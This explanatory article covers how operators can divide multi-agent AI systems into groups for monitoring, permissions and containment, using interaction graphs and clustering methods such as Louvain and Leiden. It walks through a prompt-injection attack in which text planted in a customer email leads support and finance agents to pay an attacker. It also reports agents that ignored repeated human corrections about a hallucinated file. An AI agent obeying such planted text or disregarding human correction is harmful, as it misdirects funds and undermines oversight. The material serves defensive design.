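# Dividing multi-agent AI systems into groups for monitoring, permissions and containment

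## What dividing an agent system into groups is for

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents that can affect one another while they work, usually because they share a task, a file system or a stream of messages. An agent is a language model running in a loop that can call tools and send messages to other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, breaks the loop into three steps: planning how to make progress on the task, acting with the available tools, and observing the outcome.

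The model produces only text, and the harness, ordinary software around the model, turns that text into action. When the model writes a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format, such as a search for order 4471, the harness runs the search and puts the result into the model's input. The harness adds messages from other agents in the same way, as text in the input that also holds the agent's instructions.

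Some systems have an orchestrator, an agent that hands out subtasks to other agents and collects their results. The orchestrator may also route information, allocate resources and check outputs, according to *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues.

Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and as of mid-2026 they had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions. The exceptions were coding tools, in which an orchestrator starts worker agents for parallel subtasks, and office agents that encounter each other through shared documents, calendars or code.

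### The interaction graph, and a small example

An interaction graph shows a system's agents, tools or data stores as nodes and their interactions as links. Reid and colleagues count as a link any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both can read and write. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its own summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recounts a public experiment in which a graph of messages alone would have left out the file that misled most of the agents. One of several agents sharing a file system hallucinated a contact list and asked a second agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and had become corrupted, and they put all their efforts into recovering it, although humans told them repeatedly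 that there had never been a list.

The following sections all use one small, invented example. A company has three finance agents, each linked to the other two: F1 reads invoices, F2 drafts payments and F3 approves payments. It also has three support agents, linked in the same way: S1 reads customer email, S2 searches orders and S3 issues refunds. S3 is also linked to F2, because some refunds have to go out as bank payments. At times the example includes an orchestrator, O, linked to all six agents.

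A group is a set of nodes that the operator (whoever runs the system) treats as one unit for monitoring, permissions or containment. Without O, the obvious division is into two groups, finance and support. Six of the seven links then connect nodes in the same group. The seventh, S3–F2, is a boundary link, which connects nodes in different groups.

### Why an operator wants units of this size

If the operator supervises the six agents one at a time, they may miss failures that arise from interactions between agents. Gradient Institute (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warned that combining safe agents does not guarantee a safe system, and Reid and colleagues conclude that governance has to address the system of interacting agents as a whole. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of agents. Six agents form 15 pairs,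 while sixty form 1,770. The Cooperative AI Foundation, in its call for research proposals *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, doubts that oversight designed for individual agents will carry over easily to large populations, and asks for tools that help overseers understand how those populations are structured.

Treating the whole system as one unit also fails, because the controls are too coarse. A single monitor would have to process everything the agents log. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with cyber agencies from four other countries, describes such logs as large, often repetitive and loosely structured. A single permission set would let S1, which reads mail from strangers, approve payments. With a single off switch, shutting down support because of a bad email would also halt supplier payments.

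Groups are a compromise between the two, and an operator might want them for three purposes. The first is monitoring. A monitor that covers all of finance can compare the invoice, the draft and the approval, and detect a payment that has no invoice. If F1, F2 and F3 each had a separate monitor, the work would look normal to each one.

The second purpose of groups is to set permissions. The rule is least privilege, which means each component gets only the permissions its task needs. In one of the Directorate's scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits all that access and can change contracts and approve payments. Giving each group one permission set would prevent the worst of this, and there would be few sets to write and review. But this is looser than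 least privilege, because with a single set for finance, F1 would hold the right to approve payments, even though the company presumably split drafting from approval to keep that right in one place.

The last purpose is containment. A fault's blast radius is everything a faulty or compromised component can affect before someone stops it. The Directorate recommends keeping it small through isolation and segmentation, as network engineers have long done with computers. In the example, this means having one switch that cuts support off from finance while both keep running.

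### Near-decomposability

The theory behind such divisions is older than AI agents. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem then behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

Simon's illustration is a building with perfect outer insulation. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after several hours the cubicles within a room have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is almost uniform. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had worked out how to represent such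 a system mathematically as a set of independent subsystems plus an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem.

The same calculation works on the example. Treat each agent as a cubicle and each team as a room, and write down the rate at which heat flows between every pair:

| | F1 | F2 | F3 | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **F1** | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **F2** | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | ε |
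| **F3** | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **S1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| **S2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| **S3** | 0 | ε | 0 | 1 | 1 | – |

The large entries form two blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is at most ε. If the rates are per hour and ε is 0.01, temperature differences within a team halve in about 14 minutes, while the difference between the teams takes about 104 hours to halve. Even if ε is 1, which makes the link between the teams as strong as any other, the difference between them still takes about 95 minutes to halve, because all the heat that moves between the teams has to pass through that one link.

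Simon remarks that one thermometer per room can describe a whole building, but this works only once the cubicles in each room have reached the same temperature. The idea appeals to operators because it suggests that one monitor per group would be enough. However, F1, F2 and F3 do different jobs and never become alike in that way, so a monitor that tracked only finance's total spending or message count could easily miss a single bad payment.

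Simon thought that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but that the property is common in nature and in formal organisations. He noted an exception in the economy, where consumption is strongly tied to most other sectors. The counterpart in an agent system is a hub, such as an orchestrator or a shared memory, that is linked to a large share of the other nodes. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) expresses the accuracy of the near-decomposability approximation in terms of the maximum coupling between groups and properties of the groups themselves, so a hub is a problem even when the average tie between groups is weak.

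A more serious difficulty is that heat flow is linear, so a small leak has a small effect. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a later commentary, points out that in non-linear systems small initial differences can lead to large differences in outcome, which casts doubt on whether subsystems can be disentangled at all. However, *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems* (2015) proves that non-linear modules still behave approximately as the sum of their parts if each module forgets its initial conditions exponentially fast and the modules and the larger system run on sufficiently different timescales. There is little reason to expect language-model agents to meet either condition. An agent that writes a false note into a lasting memory does not forget it exponentially fast. As for timescales, Reid and colleagues warn that failures among agents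 can cascade faster than a human can intervene, so the "short run" in which finance is independent of support may end before anyone looks at an alert.

### Three meanings of "separable"

When someone calls finance and support separable, they may have any of three claims in mind.

1. **Little traffic crosses the boundary.** Messages and calls between the groups are a small share of the total. This is the agents' version of Simon's weak interaction.
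2. **No authority crosses it.** No agent in one group holds a permission that belongs to the other, and no agent in the other group will use such a permission at its request.
3. **No influence can cross it.** Nothing that happens in one group can change what the other does, whether through a message, a shared file or a channel missing from the graph.

An operator can check the first by counting in the logs, because it describes what the agents have done so far. The other two concern what the agents could do, which an operator can't determine even from a year of uneventful logs.

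A link between two groups can carry little traffic and still give one full authority over the other. Suppose S3–F2 carries one in every hundred messages in the system. The groups then look well separated, yet each of those messages asks finance to send money. Conversely, support could send finance thousands of sales figures a day, purely as information, without gaining any authority over payments.

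Removing the authority does not remove the influence either. Support would have no authority over payments if F2 ignored all its requests and drafted refunds only when a human entered them. But if F2 looked up the payee's bank details in a customer record that S1 updates from incoming email, an attacker could still redirect a payment by emailing support a "new account number". An agent that exercises authority across a boundary does, however, influence the other side. The third claim is therefore the most demanding, and containment requires it.

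### From an email to a payment

In the original example, with the S3–F2 link in place and no orchestrator, an attack could run as follows.

1. An attacker writes to customer support. Below an ordinary complaint sits text aimed at the model: the company owes this customer $4,800, a manager has already approved the refund, and the money must go to the bank account given below.
2. S1 fetches the email with a tool call. The planted text lands in its input next to its instructions, and the model treats the claims as facts of the case. This is prompt injection. S1 sends S3 a tidy summary: refund approved, new account details.
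3. S3 issues refunds on the strength of such summaries every day. This one has to go to a bank account, so S3 sends a request to F2 over the boundary link.
4. F2 drafts the payment. F3 compares the draft with the request, finds that they match, and approves it.

S1 has no permission to make payments, and no agent used a permission it did not hold. The Directorate calls this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone with few privileges gets an agent with many to do what they could not do directly. It works partly because, as Reid and colleagues observe, agents tend to assume that someone has authorized the requests they receive from upstream. The whole attack added one message to the traffic across the boundary.

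F3 looks like a safeguard here, but the evidence on such checks is discouraging. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. They also cite Kim and co-workers, who evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Both results concern accidental errors, not attacks, so they bear on F3 only indirectly. F3 would be a better check if it looked up the order itself, but S2 is the agent that searches orders, and F3 has no link to it. Adding one would create a second link across the boundary, so the safer design would look less separable by the first meaning.

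The Directorate describes a similar route in another of its hypothetical scenarios. An attacker compromises a scheduling component attached to an agent that sorts support tickets, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The Directorate attributes this to poor segmentation and to permissions that the organisation granted at start-up and never checked again.

In the six-agent graph, the operator can block the attack by cutting S3–F2, because every path from support to finance uses that link, but this also stops refunds by bank payment. Adding the orchestrator, O, brings the graph to 13 links, four of which cross the boundary if O counts as part of finance. S1 can then pass its false summary to O, and O can assign the payment to F2 without involving S3. To isolate support from finance, the operator would have to cut O's three links to support as well as S3–F2, and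 support would lose its coordinator.

Hyland and colleagues argue that orchestrators must have limits of their own, because if coordination requires one highly capable agent with unrestricted access to all information and tools, the designers have rebuilt the single all-powerful system at the orchestrator level. They suggest giving orchestrators narrow routing mandates, or using several that cross-check one another. In the example, a narrow mandate might let O tell F2 that a refund is waiting, while F2 takes the amount and account number from a record that no support agent can edit.

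## Recording interactions and building the graph

The example's seven links came from a description of who works with whom. In a running system, the operator has to build the graph from records, and their choices in building it affect which groups a clustering algorithm can find.

The graph is usually built from a trace, which records one run as a tree of timed steps called spans. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) collected traces to study fault detection, with separate spans for agent activity, model calls, tool calls, memory and delegation between agents. A typical run had tens to a few hundred spans.

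The step from one agent to the next is often the hardest part of an interaction to recover. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a five-agent system in which each agent writes its own log, so following a request requires joining the logs of every agent it reached. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records each handoff explicitly, logging one span when an agent sends a message and another when the recipient gets it. Without a similar record, S3's refund request might appear in F2's log only as text of unknown origin.

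### What counts as a node

The simplest choice is one node per role, so that F2 is a single node however often it runs. But combining runs can create false paths. If F2 keeps no memory, receives a request from S3 in one run and sends a draft to F3 in another, the graph shows a path from S3 to F3 even though nothing from S3 could have passed through F2 to F3. Using one node per run removes the false path, but the graph then grows with every task, and most of its nodes soon represent runs that have ended. Role nodes are better for drawing groups because permissions and off switches have to attach to something that lasts. Run nodes are better for tracing a particular fault.

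A graph that contains only agents also omits what they share. If F1 and F3 run on the same model, they may make the same mistake on the same invoice, and the cause would not appear in any message between them. The operator could add the model as a node, but if all six agents use it, it becomes a hub that connects the finance agents to the support agents. Labeling each agent with its model records the shared dependency without adding those connections.

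Credentials are easy to overlook. If S3 and F2 reach the bank through different tools that use the same key, revoking the key stops both. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that a tool call can create a new credential or account, or even a new actor with its own authority, without changing the agent's list of tools. A graph drawn at start-up would lack the new node.

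The graph should include data stores because agents influence one another through them, as happened with the file that seemed to prove a contact list had existed. *EAIR* (2026), which studies agent systems in companies, uses agents, tools and documents as nodes and records the time and channel of each interaction.

### What counts as a link

Messages, delegations and tool calls all leave records. If the graph shows them all as the same kind of link, the operator cannot tell whether a link between groups transfers authority or only information.

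Reliance is harder to record. A log may list everything F2 read before it drafted a payment without showing which item supplied the account number. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, keeps the two kinds of information apart in a graph with two layers. The nodes are agents, decisions, tool calls and outside resources such as files or database rows, and each has a type and a time. The execution layer shows which agent acted and how control passed from step to step, which the trace gives directly. The dependency layer links a step to the earlier state it used, and each of these links has one of three grades:

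- **Observed:** the trace shows the access, for example an edit to a named file.
- **Declared:** the operator added logging that records the access.
- **Inferred:** nobody logged the access, and the link rests on a stated assumption.

The weakest assumption is that every step used everything before it. A run of *n* steps then has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 dependency links, whatever the steps did. The median run in one of Zhao's coding datasets has 122 steps, so it would have 7,381 links. Observed links are also limited, because they show only that two steps touched the same resource, and the second may have ignored what it found. In one dataset, the trace did not show which of the earlier database reads a write had used, so Zhao linked the write to all of them.

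Zhao also tested whether it matters where the dependency links point. Each run was given a counterfeit graph, in which every step had the same number of dependencies but they were attached to different earlier steps. A simple model then predicted whether the run had failed, using the size of the run and four summary features of either the real or the counterfeit graph. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions on one dataset scored 0.665 with the real graphs and 0.654 with the counterfeits. On another, they scored 0.804 with the real graphs and 0.811 with the counterfeits. After correction for multiple tests, the scores for real and counterfeit graphs did not differ significantly on any of the six datasets.

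This shows that a graph can help predict failures even when its links point to the wrong places. Accurate links may still be useful, since rewiring could not change two of the four features, and containment depends on following a particular path.

*EAIR* found that a graph was also unnecessary for one kind of audit. An AI auditor examined 100 runs with planted problems, using an annotated graph, a bare graph or no graph. A reviewer who did not know which of these the auditor had used concluded that it had found the planted mechanisms in all three conditions. However, the auditor always had the raw logs and did not have to decide where to put a boundary.

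When the log lacks a link, developers sometimes infer it from timing. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) links two steps with the same parent if the first ended before the second started, then removes links that a longer chain already implies. The resulting graph shows the order of execution, but it would be misleading as a map of influence because it would link F1 to S2 whenever O happened to call S2 after F1 had finished.

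*AgentTrails* (2026) uses a language model to refine the draft graph, but keeps the model's edits distinguishable from links recorded explicitly in the log. Its developers had annotated only 10 traces by hand, with 234 dependency links, and had not finished the evaluation. *ExecWeave* (2026) also keeps track of where the evidence for each link came from when it joins an agent's trace to system-level records. Those records matter when an agent runs a script, because the tool log may contain the command but not every file the script changed.

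Some facts do not fit on a link between two nodes. In the capability graphs that *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) analyses, a link from one capability to another means that the first is enough to obtain the second, so it cannot show that two capabilities are both needed. A payment in the example needs both a draft from F2 and an approval from F3, so a fault that reaches both is much worse than a fault that reaches only one. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* gives a similar case, in which an organisation allows an agent to read sensitive data or to publish externally, but never both. It uses a hypergraph, where one link can join more than two nodes.

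### Direction and the time window

Influence can run one way, so a graph without directions loses information that containment needs. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, build a directed graph, the system view, while the agents work. It starts with the user, the first agent and an arrow between them, and then grows as follows:

1. When an agent calls a tool, the system adds a new node for that call, with an arrow from the agent. The node stores the arguments of the call.
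2. When the tool returns a result, the system adds an arrow back to the agent.
3. When an agent retrieves material from a database, the system adds an arrow from the database to the agent.
4. When one agent messages another, the system adds an arrow from sender to recipient.

For the refund attack, the system view would contain a path from the email tool through S1, S3, F2 and F3 to the payment tool. But it would miss the variant in which S1 changes a customer's bank details and F2 later looks them up, because the update and the lookup are separate tool calls and none of the four rules joins them. Ji and colleagues also label tools by whether their output is trustworthy, so a label on the lookup could still trigger a warning, but the graph would not show that the bad account number came through S1.

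The system view covers one round, which means a user's request and everything the agents do in response. Ji and colleagues clear both the graph and the agents' memory between rounds, and a memory module brings back selected entries together with their links. They explain that keeping the graph can raise a false alarm by connecting a user's web search in one round to a request for a photo in the next. Clearing only the graph is unsafe, because a malicious instruction from the search could stay in the agents' memory and take effect in the next round with no record of its source.

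One round is too short for drawing groups because it shows only the agents that one task needed. A longer window can still miss rare links. If support makes ten bank refunds a month, scattered at random, about 71% of days have none, so a graph of any of those days lacks the S3–F2 link. A one-year window would catch it but might also include agents and permissions that the company has since removed.

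### Observed traffic and permitted interactions

An observed graph contains the interactions that took place. It helps an operator see how work normally flows and which agents a shared monitor should cover. A permitted graph contains every interaction the system allows, including those through unused channels. An operator needs it to find out how far a fault could spread.

Before a multi-agent system runs, *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extracts a static graph of allowable paths from the system's architecture, including the agents' roles and tool lists. At run time, it builds a dynamic graph of agents and tools from events recorded with OpenTelemetry, a common standard for software traces. The dynamic graph's links have timestamps and carry message content, tool arguments and results. In one of the paper's two case studies, a ledger that all the agents share is also a node.

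An operator with both graphs can compare them. A link that appears only in the dynamic graph is either a violation or a gap in the static graph, while a link that appears only in the static graph may be a permission that nobody needs.

The pair still leaves things out. Zhao classes *SentinelAgent*'s coverage of dependencies as partial, so the graph may show that an agent read the ledger without showing which entry it relied on. *SentinelAgent* also notes that real systems often fail to enforce authorization for tools, so the static graph may omit actions an agent can take. In the paper's email case study, the attacks used the same routes as legitimate mail, so the researchers had to examine the content as well as the path.

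A permitted graph that relies on tool names can also be badly wrong. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) reports an exercise in which a commercial coding agent sorted its own tools into ten classes of effect, such as writing a file or reaching a person. For five of the ten, banning the tools named for that effect would not have prevented it, because the agent could produce the same effect through a general command shell. The agent classified the tools from their descriptions, so this is a rough estimate, not an audit. Still, if an operator removes S1's "write file" tool but leaves it a shell, S1 can still write files and the link remains.

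Permissions also change during a task. *CreepScope* (2026) replayed the same tasks under four authorization schemes and counted the permissions that stayed available after they were used. Two schemes left an average of 13 "stale capability-steps", while a scheme that leased permissions for one step at a time left none. A permitted graph is therefore accurate only for one moment, unless it includes every permission an agent could hold at any point.

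The difference between the two graphs is largest for rare links. Suppose again that S3–F2 carries 1% of the messages and the other six links share the rest equally. If the operator weights links by messages and deletes those below 5% from the graph to reduce clutter, finance and support become disconnected. They then appear perfectly contained, but the refund attack needs only one message over S3–F2, which still exists in the system. Weighting links by the money they can release would make S3–F2 one of the most important.

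A graph of permitted interactions can have too many links to help with grouping. If all six agents can write to a shared drive, each can influence the others, so the graph accurately links all 15 pairs but gives a clustering algorithm no basis for dividing them. A sensible approach is to propose groups from observed traffic, which varies more between pairs, and then check every proposed boundary against the permitted graph, counting rarely used links in full.

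### Linking agents that share a tool

In projection, the operator removes a tool or data store, such as a shared drive, from the graph and links every pair of agents that used it. If ten agents each call one shared tool, projection creates 10 × 9/2 = 45 links, although no agent has messaged another. Keeping the tool as a node gives ten links. For a hundred agents, projection creates 4,950 links, while keeping the node gives 100.

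The 45 links are misleading if the tool gives the agents no way to affect one another, as with a currency converter that stores nothing between calls. If the tool is a shared memory that all ten agents can write to, each of the 45 pairs is a possible channel. Even then, the version with ten links is more useful, because it shows the operator that a control on the memory would cut all of those channels.

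Projection can also erase the division the operator is looking for. If all six agents in the example use the same currency converter, projecting it links all 15 pairs, and nine of those 15 links cross between finance and support, compared with one of seven before.

### Two graphs of Moltbook

In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) show how much such choices matter in a large population. They studied Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post in topic communities called submolts and comment on one another's posts. Over the first twelve days, they collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from 15,083 active accounts in 759 submolts. They could not tell which accounts were autonomous agents and which had humans behind them.

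They built two graphs from this data. The co-participation graph links two agents that posted in the same submolt. The comment graph links each commenter to the post's author.

Projecting the 12,039 links between agents and submolts into a co-participation graph produced 31,995,740 links between agents. Price and colleagues attribute this density to one general-purpose submolt, m/general. A single submolt with about 8,000 posters would produce about that many links.

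To limit its dominance, they considered three ways of weighting the links. In a submolt with ten posters, the first gives each of the 45 links a weight of 1, for a total of 45. The second gives each link 1/9, so that each agent's links add up to 1 and the submolt's total is 5. The third gives each link 1/45, for a total of 1. They chose the second and kept only the heaviest tenth of the links. Then they ran Louvain, a standard clustering algorithm, on both graphs.

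| | Co-participation | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 9,999 | 14,067 |
| Links | about 3.2 million | 108,512 |
| Groups | 79 | 56 |
| Agents in the largest group | 7,291 | 1,791 |
| Median group size | 4 | 128 |
| Links between groups | 35.2% | 69.6% |
| Modularity (Q) | 0.653 | 0.299 |

Modularity is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected by chance. The default resolution had produced a few very large groups, so Price and colleagues set it to 2 for both graphs, which doubles the amount subtracted for chance and favours smaller groups.

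Judged by Q, the forum has strong groups when the links are shared submolts and much weaker ones when the links are comments. The definition of a link may not be the only cause of this difference. The first graph contains only agents that posted, while the second includes agents that only commented, and the researchers filtered only the first by weight. An operator who chose either graph would also be choosing which agents to include and whether to filter by weight, perhaps without noticing.

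The higher score does not come with more useful groups, either. In the co-participation graph, the median group has four members, while the largest holds 73% of the agents, so a monitor for that group would cover most of the forum.

Filtering alone also changes the number of groups and Q. Keeping only the 100 agents with the strongest ties in the co-participation graph gave five groups and a Q of 0.39. When Price and colleagues instead left out every submolt with more than 100 members, they got 99 groups among 804 agents and a Q of 0.90. Both results use a resolution of 1, so in that respect they can be compared with each other but not with the table.

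The graph also depends on the time window. Before 4 February, the full co-participation graph had 5,472 agents and 8.7 million links. By 8 February, it had almost twice as many agents and 3.7 times as many links. The median account's first and last recorded actions were only 2.48 minutes apart, so many linked pairs were probably never active at the same time.

The comment graph is also incomplete because the forum's interface returned at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments. Links are therefore missing around the most popular posts, where a harmful message would reach the most agents. For the same forum, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) also linked each agent that replied to a comment to the comment's author. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reported a Q of 0.352, but its figures for density and average number of links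 imply a graph of only about 380 nodes.

Some evidence suggests that the forum has groups of some kind. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the forum's interaction network had substantially higher modularity than randomly rewired networks in which each account kept the same number of links. This finding doesn't settle which graph an operator should use.

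Neither of Price and colleagues' graphs is suited to containing a malicious post. One links agents that share a submolt, which does not prove that one agent read another's post. A comment is better evidence, but the other graph links the commenter to the author, while the post's influence runs from the author to the commenter. Reversing the comment links would change the graph almost completely, because only about 1% of them had a counterpart in the opposite direction. The operator would also need a log of which agents read the post without commenting.

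## Choosing a clustering method and knowing what it assumes

A clustering algorithm proposes groups by searching for the division of an interaction graph that best fits its definition of a good group. Different algorithms use conflicting definitions. Most look for nodes that interact a lot with one another, while others look for nodes that interact with the same third parties, even if they never contact each other. The operator therefore has to decide what the groups are for before choosing an algorithm.

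| Method | Members of a good group | Direction of links | Overlap | Effect of a hub | Could suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Louvain, Leiden) | have more links to one another than chance predicts | usually ignores it | no | a busy hub hides the teams | monitoring |
| Stochastic block model | have the same chances of linking to each group | can use it | not in the basic form | the hub can form its own group | permissions |
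| Minimum cut | have few links to outsiders | can use it | no | may cut off a single node | containment |
| Spectral | get similar values from the graph's matrix | usually ignores it | no | a balanced hub lands in the middle | monitoring |
| Infomap | keep a random walker among themselves | uses it | not in the basic form | the hub carries the walker across | monitoring |
| Overlapping methods | form dense sets that may share nodes | usually ignore it | yes | the hub can join several groups | monitoring |
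| Similar neighbours | link to the same nodes | can use it | no | the hub makes all nodes look alike | permissions |

The last column follows from what the methods assume, not from trials on agent systems.

### Modularity

To calculate modularity (*Q*), let *m* be the number of links in the graph. For each group, let *e* be the number of links inside it and *K* its total degree, which is the number of link ends attached to its nodes. A link inside the group adds two to *K*, and a boundary link adds one. Then

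*Q* = the sum over all groups of [*e*/*m* − (*K*/2*m*)²].

The squared term is the share of links expected to fall inside the group by chance. The graph has 2*m* link ends, and the group holds a fraction *K*/2*m* of them. If someone cut every link in half and rejoined the halves at random, a link would have both ends in the group with probability of about (*K*/2*m*)². If links have weights, sums of weights replace the counts. Putting the whole graph in one group always gives a score of 0, because both terms equal 1.

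Without the orchestrator, the example has seven links. Each team has three links inside it and a total degree of 7, so *Q* = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 0.357.

This formula ignores the direction of links. To run Louvain on their comment graph, Price and colleagues added up the comments in both directions between each pair of agents, although very few pairs had commented on each other. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) also combines the two directions, in a simulation that regroups its agents every round. Each agent rates from 1 to 5 how strongly it identifies with every other agent, and the simulation averages the two ratings for each pair. Ratings of 5 and 1 therefore give the same average as two ratings of 3. If the links were permissions, combining the two directions would hide which agent could command the other.

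### Louvain and Leiden

Trying every possible division is hopeless on all but tiny graphs, so algorithms search for a good one. Louvain works as follows:

1. Put every node in a group of its own.
2. Visit the nodes one at a time. Move each to the neighbouring group that raises *Q* most, or leave it where it is if no move helps. Keep going round until nothing moves.
3. Collapse each group into one node, add up the links between groups, and repeat step 2 on the smaller graph. Stop when *Q* no longer rises.

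In the example, suppose Louvain visits F1 first. Joining F3 would raise *Q* by 0.102, while joining F2 would raise it by only 0.082, because F2 has more links and so is more likely to be linked to F1 by chance. F1 therefore joins F3. Adding F2 to their group then raises *Q* by 0.163, compared with 0.051 if F2 joined S3. Support forms in the same way. Merging the two teams would lower *Q* by 0.357, so the algorithm stops.

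On larger graphs, the order in which Louvain visits the nodes can change the result. Khodabandeh, Ezaz and Ezzati-Jivan (2024), in *Network Analysis of Microservices*, applied Louvain to calls between the small programs that make up Alibaba's services. They tried random seeds from 0 to 1,000 and kept the one with the highest *Q*. They had chosen Louvain over three other algorithms partly because its *Q* was 0.67, while the others scored between 0.58 and 0.61. Comparing *Q* favoured Louvain, since two of the three rivals do not try to maximise it. Louvain also had the best silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated the groups are, but neither score measures whether the groups match anything an operator cares about.

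Louvain can also produce groups that are internally disconnected, a defect that went largely unnoticed for years, according to *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018). Suppose one node is the only bridge between two halves of a group. If Louvain moves that node to another group where it has stronger ties, the halves are no longer connected, but moving any one of the remaining nodes may not raise *Q*. Louvain then collapses the disconnected group into one node and can't split it afterwards. In the paper's experiments, up to 16% of Louvain's groups were disconnected and up to 25% were badly connected. Running the algorithm again on its own output raised *Q* but made this problem worse.

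For an operator, such a group would put one monitor in charge of two sets of agents that interact only through an outsider.

Leiden adds a refinement step before the collapse. Inside each group, it starts again from single nodes and merges only those that are well connected to the group. It then collapses these subgroups instead of the whole groups, so disconnected parts of a group can separate in the next round. Traag and colleagues prove that every group Leiden returns is connected. In their tests, Leiden was also faster than Louvain and reached a higher *Q*, for example 0.839 against 0.826 on a network of 317,080 nodes. There is little reason to use Louvain when Leiden is available. However, Leiden usually maximises the same *Q*, so it doesn't correct faults in *Q*.

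### How a hub hides the teams

Now link the orchestrator, O, once to each of the six agents. The graph has 13 links. With O in finance, nine of them fall inside the two groups, whose total degrees are 16 and 10, so

*Q* = 9/13 − (16² + 10²)/26² = 0.166.

This is the best score any division can reach, and moving O to support gives the same score. Putting O in a group of its own gives 0.112. Because the two team placements have the same *Q*, the order in which the algorithm visits the nodes determines which team O joins. If the operator gave each group one permission set, that arbitrary order would determine whether the orchestrator could approve payments.

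A real orchestrator is likely to carry more traffic than the other links. If each of O's links has a weight of 5, the total weight is 37, and the same division scores

*Q* = 21/37 − (52² + 22²)/74² = −0.015.

One undivided group scores 0, which is better. The two-team division drops below zero once O's links weigh more than about 4.2.

Checking the two-way splits is enough to show that no division scores above zero. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, prove a result by Dinh and Thai which implies that if any division scores above zero, some division into two groups does too. Seven nodes can be split into two groups in only 63 ways. For a split to score above zero, the number of links inside the side without O must exceed *K*²/4*m*, where *K* is that side's total degree. None of the 63 splits meets this condition. Finance and support together come closest, with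 3 links against a threshold of 3.27. A perfect search for the highest *Q* would therefore return the whole system as one group, even though the ties inside each team have not changed.

The extreme case is a pure star, in which *n* agents communicate only with O. Here no division can score above zero, and the proof is short. Take any division and let *k* be the number of agents that share a group with O. Every other group has no links inside it, so it contributes a negative amount. O's group has *k* internal links and a total degree of *n* + *k*. Since *m* = *n*, it contributes

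*k*/*n* − ((*n* + *k*)/2*n*)² = −((*n* − *k*)/2*n*)².

This is never positive, and it is zero only when *k* = *n*, meaning everything is in one group. So an operator who runs Leiden on a strictly centralised system learns nothing about how to divide it, however different the agents' jobs are.

McDiarmid and Skerman list other graphs in which no division scores above zero, including those in which nearly all pairs are linked. For six agents, a division can score above zero only if at least four of the 15 possible links are missing. If a shared drive links all 15 pairs, no division can score above zero.

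The simplest remedy is to remove the hub, cluster the remaining agents, and treat the hub as a separate unit with its own monitor and permissions. In the example, this restores the two teams and the score of 0.357. O still influences the other agents, though, so a containment plan has to count all of O's links.

### The resolution limit

Modularity can also miss obvious groups because they are small compared with the whole graph. We can see this by working out when merging two groups, A and B, raises *Q*. *K*(A) and *K*(B) are their total degrees, and *e*(A,B) is the number of links between them.

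- The merger turns those links into internal ones, which adds *e*(A,B)/*m*.
- The chance term grows from (*K*(A)² + *K*(B)²)/4*m*² to (*K*(A) + *K*(B))²/4*m*², an increase of *K*(A) × *K*(B)/2*m*².

The merger therefore raises *Q* whenever

*K*(A) × *K*(B) < 2*m* × *e*(A,B).

The right-hand side depends on the size of the whole graph. In a graph with 5,000 links, merging two groups joined by a single link increases *Q* if each group has a total degree under 100. For example, if two teams of ten agents have every pair inside each team linked and one link between the teams, each team has a total degree of 91, so merging them increases *Q*.

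Fortunato and Barthélemy illustrated this in *Resolution limit in community detection* with a ring of 30 groups. Each group has five nodes, all linked to one another, and a single link joins it to the next group. The obvious division into 30 groups has a *Q* of 0.876, but joining neighbouring groups in pairs raises it to 0.888. Groups with more outside links are harder to detect, and *Q* can miss groups that contain up to a quarter of all the links in the graph.

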